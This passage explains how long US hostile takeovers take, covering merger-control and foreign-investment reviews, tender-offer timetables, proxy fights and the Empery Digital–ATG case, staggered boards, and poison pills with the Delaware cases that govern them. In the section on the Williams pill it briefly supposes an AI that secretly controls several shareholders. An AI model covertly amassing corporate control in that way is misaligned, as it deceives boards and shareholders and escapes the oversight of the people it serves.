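| US merger control, cash tender offer | The bidder's filing | 15 calendar days | The agencies, by requesting more information |
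| US foreign-investment review | The committee accepts a complete notice | 45 days, plus 45 if it investigates | The committee, by 15 days in extraordinary cases; the parties, by refiling |
| EU bank supervision | The supervisor acknowledges a complete application | 60 working days | The supervisor, with one pause of usually up to 20 working days |
| Suit by a US state | No fixed clock | None | The court |

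American regulators review mergers for harm to competition. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the buyer in a large deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before closing. In most mergers the wait begins only after both companies have filed. A hostile target could use that rule to block a bid by never filing, so under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Running of time*, the wait in a tender offer begins when the bidder files. If the offer is in cash, the target must file within ten days. The bidder can also file without a signed agreement, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

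The Hart-Scott-Rodino waiting period is 15 calendar days for a cash tender offer and 30 for most other deals, and it can overlap with the offer period. FTC staff (2006) confirmed that a bidder may ask shareholders for their shares during the waiting period but may not buy them until it ends. The agencies can also end the period early on request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review*.

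If the agencies have doubts, they can issue a "second request" for documents and data before the first waiting period ends. This extends the wait until the bidder has answered, and in a cash tender offer the agencies then have ten more days. The target must also answer any request it receives, but it can't delay a tender offer by answering slowly, because the waiting period doesn't depend on its reply.

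Second requests can take months to resolve. Offenberg and Pirinsky studied American acquisitions announced between 2007 and 2010 and found that extra scrutiny from the agencies added 114 days. They also cite Kirchner's 2009 estimate that the average second request took 157 days to resolve. The bidder spends some of this time finding and handing over a large number of documents. An AI could probably speed up the search, but it could not make the officials read faster or agree with it. After the final waiting period, the agencies must persuade a court to stop the deal.

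A buyer sometimes withdraws its notice and files again to give the agencies another chance to resolve their doubts without a second request, which would cause a longer delay. According to Chambers, refiling usually adds 30 days.

State attorneys general often join federal suits to block a deal and sometimes sue alone. Customers and competitors can sue too, but rarely do. In June 2019 a group of states sued to stop the merger of the phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint, which the Justice Department later approved with conditions. A judge ruled for the companies in February 2020. A suit alone does not stop a deal from closing, but a court can order the companies to wait, and they often agree to do so while the case is pending. Washington and Colorado now require companies with certain ties to the state to send it copies of their federal filings. These laws add no waiting period, according to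 A&O Shearman's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026), but they give officials earlier notice of a deal they might challenge.

If Northgate were foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States might also review its bid for risks to national security. Filing is voluntary for many deals, and a hostile bidder can file without the target. The committee has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, and the president then has 15 days to decide. The first 45 days begin only when the committee accepts the notice as complete, so questions about a draft can add weeks that don't count toward these limits. A bidder that skips the filing can close sooner, but the president could later order it to sell what it bought.

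Bank supervisors must approve a bank's new owners. In the euro area, a buyer needs the European Central Bank's approval before it reaches 10% of a bank, and the supervisor judges the buyer's reputation, finances and plans. A decision is normally due within 60 working days, or about three months, of a complete application. Other approvals can take longer. Markets Media's *UniCredit Makes Voluntary Exchange Offer for Commerzbank* (2026) reported that UniCredit planned a four-week offer period but did not expect to complete the exchange of shares until the first half of 2027.

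These reviews can run at the same time, so the closing date usually depends on the slowest one. A bidder that finished every form on the first day would gain little if one agency needed six months.

### The shortest possible offer

The fastest tender offer under the 2026 rules is a friendly one. The buyer must have a negotiated agreement with the target and offer a fixed cash price for all the shares. No other offer can be pending, and the deal cannot be a buyout by company insiders. The example below is for a Delaware company and assumes that the deal needs a merger-control filing but no other approval, and that both sides have prepared every document in advance.

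| Date in August 2026 | What happens | Rule that requires the time |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 3 | The buyer announces the offer by 10 a.m. and makes its merger-control filing by 5 p.m. | First business day of the offer |
| Tuesday 4 | The target publishes its recommendation by 5:30 p.m. | Second business day of the offer; day 1 of the merger-control wait |
| Wednesday 5 to Friday 14 | Shareholders decide | Business days 3 to 10; days 2 to 11 of the wait |
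| Saturday 15 to Tuesday 18 | The offer stays open | Days 12 to 15 of the wait |
| Wednesday 19 | The buyer accepts and pays for the shares, then completes the merger | No further wait |

The deal closes 16 days after launch. The ten-business-day minimum ends on 14 August, so only merger control delays the deal for the last four days. Brady, Breheny and colleagues (2026) warned in *SEC Allows Shortened Tender Offer Periods* that antitrust review could reduce the benefit of the new order in this way. If the agencies ended the waiting period early, or the deal was too small to need a filing, the buyer could accept the shares on Saturday 15 August, after 12 days. If the offer started on a Friday, the deal would take 18 days, because the fifteenth day of the waiting period would fall on a Saturday and the rules would move its end to Monday.

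The calculation roughly matches what practising lawyers expect. In *7 Key Questions About SEC's Faster Tender Offer Path*, Ishii, Schnell and Anthony (2026) thought very well-organised parties could get from signing to closing in two and a half to three weeks. They expected about four weeks to be normal, because companies usually spend two weeks after signing on the offer documents and merger-control filings. As of June 2026, they knew of no publicly disclosed deal that had used the short period.

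A buyer with AI that could draft and check these documents in an hour might save most of those two weeks, but it would still have to wait out the 16 days. The count leaves out the private talks beforehand, which Offenberg and Pirinsky say take weeks or months.

### Why hostile bids rarely come close

Northgate can't use the short period, because Harrow's board has refused to sign an agreement. Its offer must stay open until midnight on 28 August, so it can first accept shares on 29 August, 26 days after launch. The 15-day merger-control wait ends within that time, so it causes no further delay provided the agencies have no questions. After accepting the shares, Northgate would still have to replace Harrow's directors before the merger, unless it had reached 90% ownership.

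Harrow can also slow each stage. It can look for a rival buyer, and if one appears, Northgate may have to raise its price late in the offer and wait another ten business days. Harrow can also send the merger agencies evidence that the deal would reduce competition between ports, which would make a second request more likely. If scrutiny added the 114 days that Offenberg and Pirinsky found, Northgate's earliest date would move from 29 August to 21 December.

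Statistics on tender offers are weak evidence of how hostile bidders fare. Offenberg and Pirinsky found that tender offers closed 35 to 65 days sooner than mergers, depending on the statistical model, but 99% of the offers in their sample were friendly. Buyers also tended to choose another structure when they expected trouble with regulators, since a tender offer would then cost more without being faster. Before the 2026 order, WilmerHale put the time saved on a typical timetable at only 10 to 14 days. Offenberg and Pirinsky's larger figures may partly reflect which deals buyers choose to make through tender offers.

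Harrow's poison pill is the obstacle most likely to keep Northgate from closing. While the pill is in place, Northgate cannot safely accept the shares, even if the 20 business days have passed and every regulator has approved the deal. Northgate can keep extending the offer, since American law sets no final date, but only a court or Harrow's directors can remove the pill. If the court refuses, Northgate has to persuade the directors or ask shareholders to elect new ones.

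## Proxy fights and staggered boards

Northgate needs other shareholders' votes to replace Harrow's directors. Few shareholders attend annual meetings. Most vote by proxy, authorising someone else to cast their votes as they instruct. In a proxy fight, the board and a challenger compete for these votes, usually over who should sit on the board. A proxy fight costs far less than buying a majority of the shares, but it has to follow the company's calendar, and a challenger that starts a few days late may have to wait another year.

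### The nomination window

Most American public companies have an advance notice bylaw, a company rule that sets a period for nominating directors. The window typically opens 120 days and closes 90 days before the anniversary of the last annual meeting. The challenger must name its candidates and usually has to describe their careers, its own shares and derivatives, and any agreements with other investors. Lori Will, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, explained in *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Ryan Lane* (2026) that these bylaws give the board time to assess the candidates and advise shareholders.

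Before nominating directors, a challenger may also have to ask its broker to move some shares into the challenger's name. Investors usually hold their shares through a broker, but many bylaws accept nominations only from shareholders listed on the company's register.

Suppose Harrow held its last annual meeting on 20 May 2026 and elects all nine directors every year. Northgate opened its tender offer on 3 August, so it has to wait more than nine months for the next election.

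| Date in 2027 | Step | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | The nomination window opens | Harrow's bylaws |
| 19 February | The window closes | Harrow's bylaws |
| 4 March | Last day for Harrow to ask brokers how many clients need voting materials | A federal rule: 20 business days before the record date |
| 1 April | Record date | Harrow's board, which must choose a date 10 to 60 days before the meeting |
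| Early April | Both sides send out their proxy materials | Each side, at least ten days after filing a draft with the SEC |
| About 6 May | Voting advisers publish their recommendations | The advisers' usual practice |
| 20 May | Shareholders vote | Harrow's board |

If Northgate had instead decided to bid in February 2027 and delivered its notice on Friday 19 February, it would have faced the vote 90 days later. If it had delivered the notice on Monday 22 February, Harrow could have refused it, and the next election would have been in May 2028, almost 15 months away. An AI that could draft the notice in an hour might let a challenger that noticed the deadline late still meet it. But having the notice ready in September would not make the May meeting any earlier.

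The board also chooses the meeting date and can postpone it, but under Delaware law, any shareholder can ask a court to order an annual meeting if the company has gone 13 months without one.

### From the record date to the count

Only shareholders on the record date can vote at the meeting. Shares that Northgate buys on 2 April give it no votes in May unless the seller agrees to vote as Northgate asks. Its tender offer gives it no votes either, because shareholders who tender still own their shares until Northgate pays for them.

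Each side sends shareholders a proxy card for voting and a proxy statement containing its case and a description of its candidates. Until 2022, each side's card normally listed only its own candidates, and a shareholder who wanted to vote for candidates from both sides generally had to attend the meeting. For meetings after 31 August 2022, the SEC requires a universal proxy card, on which each side must list everyone's candidates. The challenger must also ask the holders of at least 67% of the voting power for their votes.

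The universal card probably helps bidders less than it helps challengers that want only a few seats. Suppose Northgate nominates five people against Harrow's nine incumbents. In a contested election, the nine candidates with the most votes usually win. A shareholder who thinks the board needs fresh ideas but doesn't want to sell the company can now vote for two of Northgate's candidates and seven incumbents. If enough shareholders do this, Northgate gets two seats and the other seven directors keep the pill.

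Many funds own shares in thousands of companies and rely on voting advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, to recommend how to vote. Some large investors have switched to their own AI tools. In a proxy fight, the advisers usually hear from both sides and publish their recommendations about two weeks before the meeting. ISS generally asks whether the challenger has shown that the company needs to change, and which candidates are most likely to change it. It also expects a challenger seeking a majority of board seats to have a detailed plan for the business.

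Shareholders can change their minds until voting closes, because a later proxy card cancels an earlier one. Independent inspectors then count the votes, and each side can dispute individual cards. A close result can take weeks to settle. Procter & Gamble held its annual meeting on 10 October 2017, but the inspectors did not certify the result of a fight over one board seat until mid-December.

### Acting between annual meetings

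Some companies allow shareholders to replace directors sooner. Under Delaware law, shareholders can act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it. Northgate would ask shareholders to sign a form that removes Harrow's directors and elects Northgate's candidates. It would have 60 days to collect the signatures, starting when it delivered the first one to Harrow. If Northgate began preparing in early August 2026, it might finish by the end of October, more than six months before the annual meeting.

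Replacing the board by written consent would take more support than at an annual meeting, because it requires a majority of all the shares. A shareholder who ignores the form has in effect voted for the existing board.

Shareholders may also be able to call a special meeting. Delaware law lets each company decide who besides the board can call one, and companies that give shareholders this right often set the minimum holding between 10% and 25% of the shares. Removing directors at a special meeting takes the same majority.

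Many large companies forbid written consent, and some also don't let shareholders call meetings. A bidder for a company with both restrictions has to wait for the annual election.

### Empery Digital and ATG

Even a challenger that meets the deadline can spend months arguing about what its notice should have included. Empery Digital was a listed American company whose main asset was Bitcoin. In January 2026 its market value was only 73% of the value of the Bitcoin it held. Anyone who could take control at that price and sell the coins would keep the difference.

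ATG, an investment fund run by Gabi Gliksberg, started buying large numbers of Empery shares on 15 January. Three days later, Gliksberg asked ChatGPT for a timeline of the tasks in a campaign against the company. ATG reported a 5.6% stake on 26 January and a 10.4% stake two days later. Empery's board adopted a poison pill with a limit of 12.5%. On 26 February, a few days before the nomination window closed, ATG nominated nine people to replace the entire board.

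The board rejected the notice a month later. It suspected that ATG was secretly working with Tice Brown, who owned about 9% of Empery and had demanded that the company sell all its Bitcoin. ATG's notice did not mention Brown or ATG's large bet against Bitcoin. The bet protected ATG if Bitcoin's price fell and let it profit purely from closing the gap between Empery's share price and the value of its coins. The directors thought the bet gave ATG different interests from other shareholders. Empery Digital announced that the notices from ATG and Brown were "invalid and misleading" and that none of their candidates could stand.

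ATG sued on 2 April. After a three-day trial, Will found that the board had good reason to be suspicious. Gliksberg and Brown had spoken repeatedly in January before switching to self-deleting messages, and they had more likely than not discussed their plans for Empery. But Will ruled for ATG on 28 August because Empery's bylaws did not require ATG to disclose what it had left out.

The outcome of the case depended on the details of the bylaws. Shareholders had to disclose all agreements with other shareholders when proposing other business for a meeting, but not when nominating directors. A challenger nominating directors did have to name other "participants" in its campaign. Under the federal definition that Empery had adopted, these are essentially people who help pay for a campaign or ask shareholders for votes, and nothing showed that Brown had done either. The bylaws also required disclosure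 of bets against Empery's own shares, but not of bets against Bitcoin.

Delaware courts also ask whether directors acted fairly, and Will found that the board failed this test too. The board could have told shareholders about Brown and the Bitcoin bet and let them decide. Instead, it kept ATG's candidates off the ballot, which ensured that its own directors would run unopposed.

This ruling may not make future contests much quicker. Wachtell Lipton, the law firm that asked the SEC for a one-day disclosure deadline, calls the board's concerns "well-founded" and takes the case to mean that boards cannot enforce requirements missing from their bylaws. Boards can respond by adding those requirements. Will contrasted Empery with AIM ImmunoTech, whose board had lawfully rejected a notice that concealed arrangements that the company's bylaws did cover. Challengers rarely get another chance after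 such a mistake. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Gives Activists Advance Notice Bylaw Do-Over* (2025) describes an exception where the court allowed a second attempt because the board had wrongly reduced its own size during the fight.

The lawsuit took 148 days from filing to ruling. Empery Digital had scheduled its annual meeting for 29 July, but while the case continued it moved the meeting to 14 October, 11 weeks later (Empery Digital, 2026). Planning the campaign faster would not have prevented this delay, because the opponent caused it. ATG might have avoided some of it by disclosing more in February, although Brown's involvement could then have given the board other grounds to object.

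The board also used the time to change the company's business. On 30 June, Empery announced that it would invest $65 million in a quarter of an AI data centre, and in July it sold about half of its remaining Bitcoin. ATG asked the court to reopen nominations because of the new strategy, but Will refused, since shareholders would already have a choice between the board and ATG's candidates. By September, ATG had about 16% of the shares and had won the right to seek control of the whole board. That month, it announced in *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Empery Digital's Board Breached Its Fiduciary Duties* (2026) that it was cutting its slate from nine candidates to four to avoid disrupting the change of business.

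After the August ruling, Empery's arguments that ATG should lose the case for deleting messages and for other misconduct also failed. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected both in a supplementary opinion, *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Ryan Lane, et al*. The court also refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Empery Digital Loses Bid To Appeal Proxy Fight Ruling In Del*. The directors nevertheless asked the Delaware Supreme Court to reverse the decision, as Law360's *ATG Hid Alliance In Chancery Proxy Fight, Del. Justices Told* reports.

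The contest then narrowed to a disputed board seat. Law360's *Empery Faces Limited Restrictions In ATG Proxy Fight* reports that the Court of Chancery ordered Empery to give ATG five business days' notice of certain major actions while they fought over the seat. The judge rejected wider restrictions that could have given ATG too much influence over the business, and the order did not decide who would get the seat.

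### Why a staggered board takes two elections

Northgate would need longer to gain control if Harrow has a staggered board. With nine directors in three classes, shareholders elect only three each year, and Northgate needs five seats for a majority. If it wins all three seats up for election in May 2027 and all three in May 2028, it would hold three seats after the first election and six after the second, gaining control more than 21 months after launching its offer.

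If nominations close three months before each annual meeting, a bidder that starts just before the deadline waits three months for an election, and one that just misses it waits 15. A staggered board adds 12 months in either case. The table compares a staggered board with one whose members all serve three-year terms and face election together, an arrangement Delaware law does not allow.

| Type of board | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait | Elections needed |
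|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole board elected every year | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months | 1 |
| Whole board elected every three years | 3 months | 21 months | 39 months | 1 |
| Staggered board with three classes | 15 months | 21 months | 27 months | 2 |

Bidders can choose when to begin, so the shortest wait may matter more than the average, which assumes that bids are equally likely to begin at any time of year. A bidder could prepare in private for two years and then launch three months before the election of a whole board, but with a staggered board the public contest would always last at least 15 months. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, argue for this reason that a staggered board protects managers better than guaranteed three-year terms would.

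Winning two elections is also harder than winning one. Shareholders are more likely to support Northgate's candidates if it offers a firm price, such as $14 a share. But if Northgate promises to pay $14 for the next 15 months, it takes on a large risk. If a recession cuts the value of the docks to $8 a share, shareholders will elect its directors and sell, but if the value rises to $17, they will vote against it or demand more. Northgate can avoid this risk by leaving the price open, but it then has less to offer voters in the first election. Its lenders must also keep the money available throughout.

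### The evidence from hostile bids

Bidders can sometimes get around a staggered board. If the rule dividing directors into classes is only in the bylaws, shareholders may be able to repeal it, whereas they cannot amend the charter without the board. If shareholders can remove directors without cause, they need not wait for the directors' terms to end. They may also be able to enlarge the board, for example from nine seats to 19, and fill the ten new seats themselves. Bebchuk and colleagues call a staggered board "effective" if its design rules out all three methods.

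Their study used a new dataset of hostile bids for American companies from 1996 to 2000. Not one bidder won control of an effective staggered board through elections. The outcomes for an average target were also very different:

| Outcome | Without an effective staggered board | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Target stayed independent | 34% | 61% |
| First bidder bought the target | 34% | 14% |
| White knight or other later bidder bought it | 32% | 25% |

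An effective staggered board lets directors refuse a bid, but 39% of targets with one were still sold. No bidder had won control through elections, so the incumbent directors must have agreed to the sales, perhaps because the price was good enough or shareholders pressed them to sell.

Bebchuk and colleagues also estimated that effective staggered boards reduced returns for shareholders of targets of hostile bids by 8% to 10%. Shareholders of companies that stayed independent did worse than they would have if the company had accepted the bid, and higher prices in the completed deals did not make up for this.

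The *Stanford Law Review* published five responses to the study in 2002. Mark Gordon, a takeover lawyer at Wachtell Lipton, defended the board's power to refuse a bid and bargain for a better one. The figures on prices are a reasonable answer to his bargaining argument. The law professor Lynn Stout objected that the study covered only companies that had received a hostile bid. A staggered board might bring benefits years before any bid, for instance by reassuring employees and business partners that a new owner won't suddenly break the company's promises to them. In their reply, Bebchuk and colleagues presented more data that they said confirmed their findings and ruled out several other explanations. But data on bids cannot settle Stout's objection, because companies that never received a bid would also benefit.

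Later evidence limits how far the results apply. In 2008 the economists Thomas Bates, David Becher and Michael Lemmon studied takeover bids from 1990 to 2002 and found that a staggered board did not change the chance that a target would eventually be sold. They counted friendly bids as well as hostile ones, which may explain much of the difference from the 2002 study, since a staggered board does not stop directors who want to sell. The 2002 study is the better guide for a bidder whose target refuses to talk. However, it covers only five years, and companies with staggered boards may differ from others in ways that also affect the outcome.

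Large companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards since then. In 1998, 59% of a large sample of major American companies had one. By the mid-2020s, after years of pressure from pension funds and other institutions, about a tenth of companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest companies, had one. Staggered boards were still common among smaller and newly listed companies, and around two-fifths of the Russell 3000, a much broader index, had them. A bidder can therefore usually win control of a very large company in one election, but may well need two for a young technology company.

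A bidder can also win the first election and still fail to buy the company, as Air Products did after winning three seats on Airgas's board in 2010. A staggered board is this powerful only when combined with a poison pill. Without a pill, Northgate could buy 60% of Harrow's shares, and the directors would have little reason to resist an owner that was certain to replace most of them within two years. Because the pill keeps Northgate's stake small, Northgate has to win both elections mostly with other shareholders' votes.

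## Poison pills and other defences

A poison pill makes it very expensive to acquire more than a set stake in a company without its board's consent. The board attaches a right to every share, and the rights take effect if someone crosses the limit, typically 10% to 20%. All the other shareholders can then buy new shares, usually at half price, which dilutes the acquirer's stake. The directors can cancel the rights for a token payment before anyone crosses the limit, so a bidder that wins their approval avoids this dilution.

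### What crossing the limit costs

In a simple example, a company has 100 shares worth $10 each. A bidder holds 20 of them, which is over the plan's limit, so the other shareholders may buy one new share at $5 for each of the 80 they own. If they all do, the company receives $400, which raises its value from $1,000 to $1,400, and it now has 180 shares worth $7.78 each. The bidder's stake falls from 20% to 11.1%, and the value of its shares falls from $200 to $156, with the $44 difference going to the other shareholders.

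Most real plans are harsher and often let each share buy several new ones. Many also let the board hand out free shares instead, so shareholders don't have to find the cash.

| What the other holders get for each share | Bidder's stake afterwards | Value of its 20 shares | Bidder's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new share at half price | 11.1% | $156 | $44 |
| Eight new shares at half price | 2.7% | $114 | $86 |
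| One free share | 11.1% | $111 | $89 |

Buying a majority doesn't get around the plan. If the bidder held 60 of the company's 100 shares and the other shareholders bought eight half-price shares for each one they owned, the bidder's stake would drop from 60% to 14%.

A half-price plan cannot cost the bidder more than half the value of its shares, so a very rich bidder might accept the loss. But the board can adopt a new plan as soon as it has used the old one, and the bidder would face the same penalty again. Bidders therefore almost never cross the limit deliberately. Instead, they make their tender offers conditional on the board removing the pill.

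### A defence that takes a day

Directors can adopt a pill at a single meeting, by telephone if necessary, without a shareholder vote. Law firms keep draft plans ready for their clients and can do most of the work before a bidder appears.

Momentus, a Californian company that moves satellites in orbit, adopted a poison pill in November 2026. According to Hedgeweek's *Momentus adopts poison pill after investors build 12.9% stake*, the investors Ronald Burkle and Kenneth Abdalla disclosed their combined stake on 23 November. They planned to buy more shares and said they might seek changes to the board or a merger. The directors unanimously approved the one-year pill the next day. Its limit was 10% ownership, less than the two investors already held, but it generally let existing holders keep their shares if they bought no more.

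The board had some warning. On 4 November, Burkle's investment vehicle had tried to buy 1.9 million new shares from Momentus, nearly 8% of the company, and Momentus had refused. Even without warning, a board that can act overnight has a large advantage over a bidder that needs weeks to find enough sellers.

The pill has one important gap. It restricts buying shares, but Burkle and Abdalla can still ask other shareholders to vote for new directors.

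### How Delaware courts limit pills

The main legal test for takeover defences comes from a fight over Unocal, an oil company. In 1985 Mesa, a company run by the investor T. Boone Pickens, owned about 13% of Unocal and offered $54 a share in cash for enough stock to reach a majority. It planned to pay everyone else in risky bonds, which pressured shareholders to take the cash. Unocal's board offered to buy back shares from every shareholder except Mesa, for debt worth $72 a share. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed this. In 1986 the SEC ended the tactic by requiring offers to be open to all holders, but courts still use the test.

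Chandler (2011), then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, set out the test for takeover defences in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*. Courts normally defer to directors' business decisions, but directors who resist a takeover may be trying to keep their jobs, so they have to justify their actions. They must show that they investigated in good faith and had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company. Their response must also be proportionate, which means that it can't force shareholders into a particular choice or make a takeover practically impossible, and that it must fall within a range of reasonable responses.

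Later in 1985, in *Moran v. Household International*, the same court upheld a pill for the first time. Household's board had adopted it as a precaution, before anyone made a bid. The court held that directors had the power to do this but would have to justify keeping the pill if a real bidder asked them to remove it. It also thought bidders still had other options, such as asking shareholders to replace the board. Household elected all its directors every year, so a bidder could replace the whole board in one election.

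A board has less freedom to resist a bidder once it decides to sell the company. Revlon, the cosmetics company, tried to escape a hostile bid from Pantry Pride by agreeing to sell itself to the investment firm Forstmann Little. In 1986 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that once a sale had become inevitable, the directors had to get shareholders the best price and could no longer use their defences to help the buyer they preferred. This gives a target's directors a reason to insist that the company isn't for sale, because they can then keep the poison pill.

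*Selectica* (2010) is a rare case of a shareholder crossing the limit on purpose. Selectica was a small software company with large past losses that it could use to reduce future taxes. American tax law restricts such deductions if large shareholders increase their combined stake too much, so Selectica's pill had a limit of just under 5%. Trilogy, a competitor, went over it in December 2008. The board gave every other shareholder one free share for each share they owned, which cut Trilogy's stake from 6.7% to 3.3%, and then adopted a new pill. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld all of the board's actions.

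The courts were less willing to accept a 5% limit that had no tax purpose. Williams, a pipeline company, adopted such a pill in March 2020 after its share price collapsed at the start of the pandemic, although no investor was threatening it. One of the directors' aims was to catch anyone who might build a large stake before having to disclose it. Their plan also defined acting together so broadly that shareholders who behaved in similar ways could count as one holder. The Court of Chancery struck it down in 2021, ruling that a general worry about activist investors did not justify a pill and that this one was much too restrictive. The Supreme Court agreed later that year.

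A broad definition of acting together would help against an AI that secretly controlled several shareholders, because a board could treat them as one shareholder without proof of an agreement. After *Williams*, a board that wants such a definition probably needs evidence of a specific threat.

These cases left open how long a board could keep a pill against a fair offer that shareholders understood. In 1989 the law professors Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman described a danger they called substantive coercion, in which shareholders might accept too low a price because they didn't believe what the managers told them about the company's value. Gilson and Kraakman warned that managers could easily abuse this argument, and wanted them to show in detail how their own plan was better than the bid.

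William Allen, Chandler's predecessor, had taken a similar approach the year before. He ordered the conglomerate Interco to remove its pill so that shareholders could choose between a bid of $74 a share and a restructuring that Interco valued at $76. But in a 1990 case about Time, the magazine publisher, the Supreme Court said that judges should not decide which plan was better, and that directors could not leave shareholders to choose the time frame for the company's goals. That made it harder to argue that a pill had simply lasted too long.

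### Air Products and Airgas

Air Products tested that argument in its bid for Airgas, a distributor of bottled industrial gases. Airgas had a nine-member staggered board and a pill with a 15% limit. As Chandler recounts, the contest began with a private visit by Air Products' chief executive and ended exactly 16 months later.

| Date | What happened | Air Products' offer per share |
|---|---|---|
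| 15 October 2009 | Air Products privately proposes a deal | $60 in its own shares |
| 17 December 2009 | It improves the private offer | $62, up to half in cash |
| 11 February 2010 | It opens a tender offer | $60 in cash |
| 8 July 2010 | It raises the offer | $63.50 |
| 6 September 2010 | It raises the offer again | $65.50 |
| 15 September 2010 | Airgas shareholders elect three Air Products nominees and pass a bylaw bringing the next election forward | $65.50 |
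| 8 October 2010 | The Court of Chancery upholds the bylaw | $65.50 |
| 23 November 2010 | The Delaware Supreme Court strikes it down | $65.50 |
| 9 December 2010 | Air Products makes its "best and final" offer | $70 |
| 21 December 2010 | Airgas's board unanimously rejects it | $70 |
| 15 February 2011 | Chandler upholds the pill, and Air Products withdraws | None |

Airgas's directors delayed the first election to gain time to make their case and show better results as the economy recovered. In April 2010 they removed a rule that required the annual meeting by August, which let them hold it in mid-September. Competition review took most of the year, but the Federal Trade Commission had approved the deal by late October, so the review did not stop Air Products.

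The staggered board was a bigger problem. Air Products needed to win seats at two annual meetings, so it asked shareholders to pass a bylaw moving the second one forward. The bylaw, quoted in Potter Anderson's *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc*, set the next annual meeting for 18 January 2011, which would have cut the wait between elections from about a year to four months.

Most of the shares voted supported the bylaw, but vLex's *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products* notes that these were only 45.8% of all shares entitled to vote. Airgas's charter required 67% to change the staggered board. Chandler thought the bylaw changed only the date of a meeting. *Delaware Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Airgas on Annual Meeting Bylaw* (Brady, 2010) reports that the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the bylaw cut short the directors' three-year terms and in effect removed them without the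 67% vote. The next election returned to August or September 2011.

The bylaw may also have deprived Air Products of an earlier chance to win control. Airgas had urged shareholders to reject it, promising that if it failed to win a majority, they could elect a majority of the board at a special meeting on 21 June 2011. Because the bylaw passed, Airgas did not have to hold that meeting, even after the court invalidated the bylaw.

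Air Products had spent months winning a third of the board, but the three new directors did not help it much either. It had promoted them as independent, and they acted that way. They questioned Airgas's five-year plan and pressed the board to hire a third investment bank, which also concluded that $70 was too low. They then joined the rest of the board in rejecting the offer. John Clancey, a former shipping executive whom Air Products had nominated, told his colleagues, "We have to protect the pill." He testified that without it, holders of 51% of the shares might sell and leave the other 49% with few options.

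In court, Air Products argued that shareholders now knew enough to decide for themselves. Chandler largely agreed. Airgas had published four sets of quarterly results since the bid became public, and its own directors testified that shareholders were well informed. Chandler wrote that he personally thought the pill had served its purpose. But the Supreme Court had accepted that a low offer could be a threat, because shareholders might sell for too little by mistake. He had to follow its decisions, so he ruled that the board could keep the pill.

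Chandler insisted that a board could not "just say no", because it still had to justify its defence to a court. OpenCasebook's *Current US Debate (2016)* describes the resulting law more bluntly, saying that a board can keep a pill for as long as it likes if it believes the price is too low, and that a bidder can overcome it only by replacing the directors. The two positions are close in practice, because a board with independent directors and a bank's opinion that the price is too low can usually meet Chandler's standard.

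Air Products still had two ways to pursue its bid, according to Quimbee's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*. It could call a special meeting and remove the whole board with 67% of the votes, or wait for the next annual election. Airgas's directors owned about 11% of the shares, so a 67% vote would have required about three-quarters of the remaining shares. Air Products' finance chief had told its board that this was practically impossible, and the company had said publicly that it would not wait for another annual meeting. It withdrew its $5.9 billion bid shortly after the ruling, as Davis Polk's *Delaware Court Declines to Pull Airgas Poison Pill* reports.

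Airgas's shares fell more than 4% to about $61, according to CHEManager's *Air Products & Chemicals Inc Ended Its Year-long Battle for Airgas Inc*. This left shareholders who had wanted to accept $70 a share worse off. Those who kept their shares did well, because the French company Air Liquide agreed in 2015 to buy Airgas for $143 a share. American share prices had risen by more than half in the meantime, which accounts for part of that gain, but the board's claim that $70 was too low looks reasonable in hindsight.

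### What investors thought of the delay

The two bylaw rulings also let economists study how investors value a shorter wait for control. The October ruling suggested that shareholders of any Delaware company with a staggered board could move its next annual meeting to January. This would have shortened a bidder's wait by eight months at a company that normally met in September, but not at all at one that already met in January. The November ruling then reversed the change.

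In *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2011) looked at share prices around both rulings. Companies with staggered boards and meetings later in the year gained value relative to other companies after the first ruling and lost a similar amount after the second. The effects were largest for small companies and those with low profits or low valuations for their industry, where a takeover fight would matter most. Investors apparently thought a faster route to control made these companies worth more.

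This is better evidence than a simple comparison of companies with and without staggered boards, which may differ in other ways. A court ruling changes the delay at many companies on the same day, regardless of how good their managers are. Bebchuk and colleagues thought their results understated the effect, because investors had partly expected each ruling and because the bylaw would only have shortened the delay.

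However, the finding depends on a fairly small number of companies. In *Do staggered boards harm shareholders?*, Amihud and Stoyanov (2017) re-examined Cohen and Wang's 2013 version of the study. The results lost statistical significance when Amihud and Stoyanov left out a few penny stocks, companies worth less than $10 million, or shares that did not trade on an exchange. They also found no significant effect in a different sample.

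Cohen and Wang (2017), in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, replied that the companies their critics removed happened to have extreme price changes in one direction. When they removed extreme changes in both directions, the effect was significant again. It also remained when they left out every company worth less than $1 billion, which suggests that tiny companies did not produce it. Their argument is stronger than their critics', but a result that depends on the handling of a few outliers is only moderate evidence. The result also reflects what investors expected from easier takeovers, and those expectations could have been wrong.

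### Other ways to gain time

A target can look for a white knight, a buyer its board prefers to the hostile bidder. The board can exempt that buyer from the pill and sign a merger agreement with it, while the pill continues to block the hostile bidder. The new buyer still needs time to examine the company, raise money and get regulatory approval. Under *Revlon*, a board that has agreed to sell for cash can't keep the pill in place simply to protect a lower bid.

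State laws can delay a merger even after the bidder has bought most of the company. Delaware's three-year ban on such mergers exempts a shareholder who goes from below 15% to at least 85% in a single transaction. This gives a bidder a reason to keep its initial stake small and try to buy nearly all the shares in one offer. Airgas's charter also required a 67% vote for most mergers with anyone who owned 20% or more.

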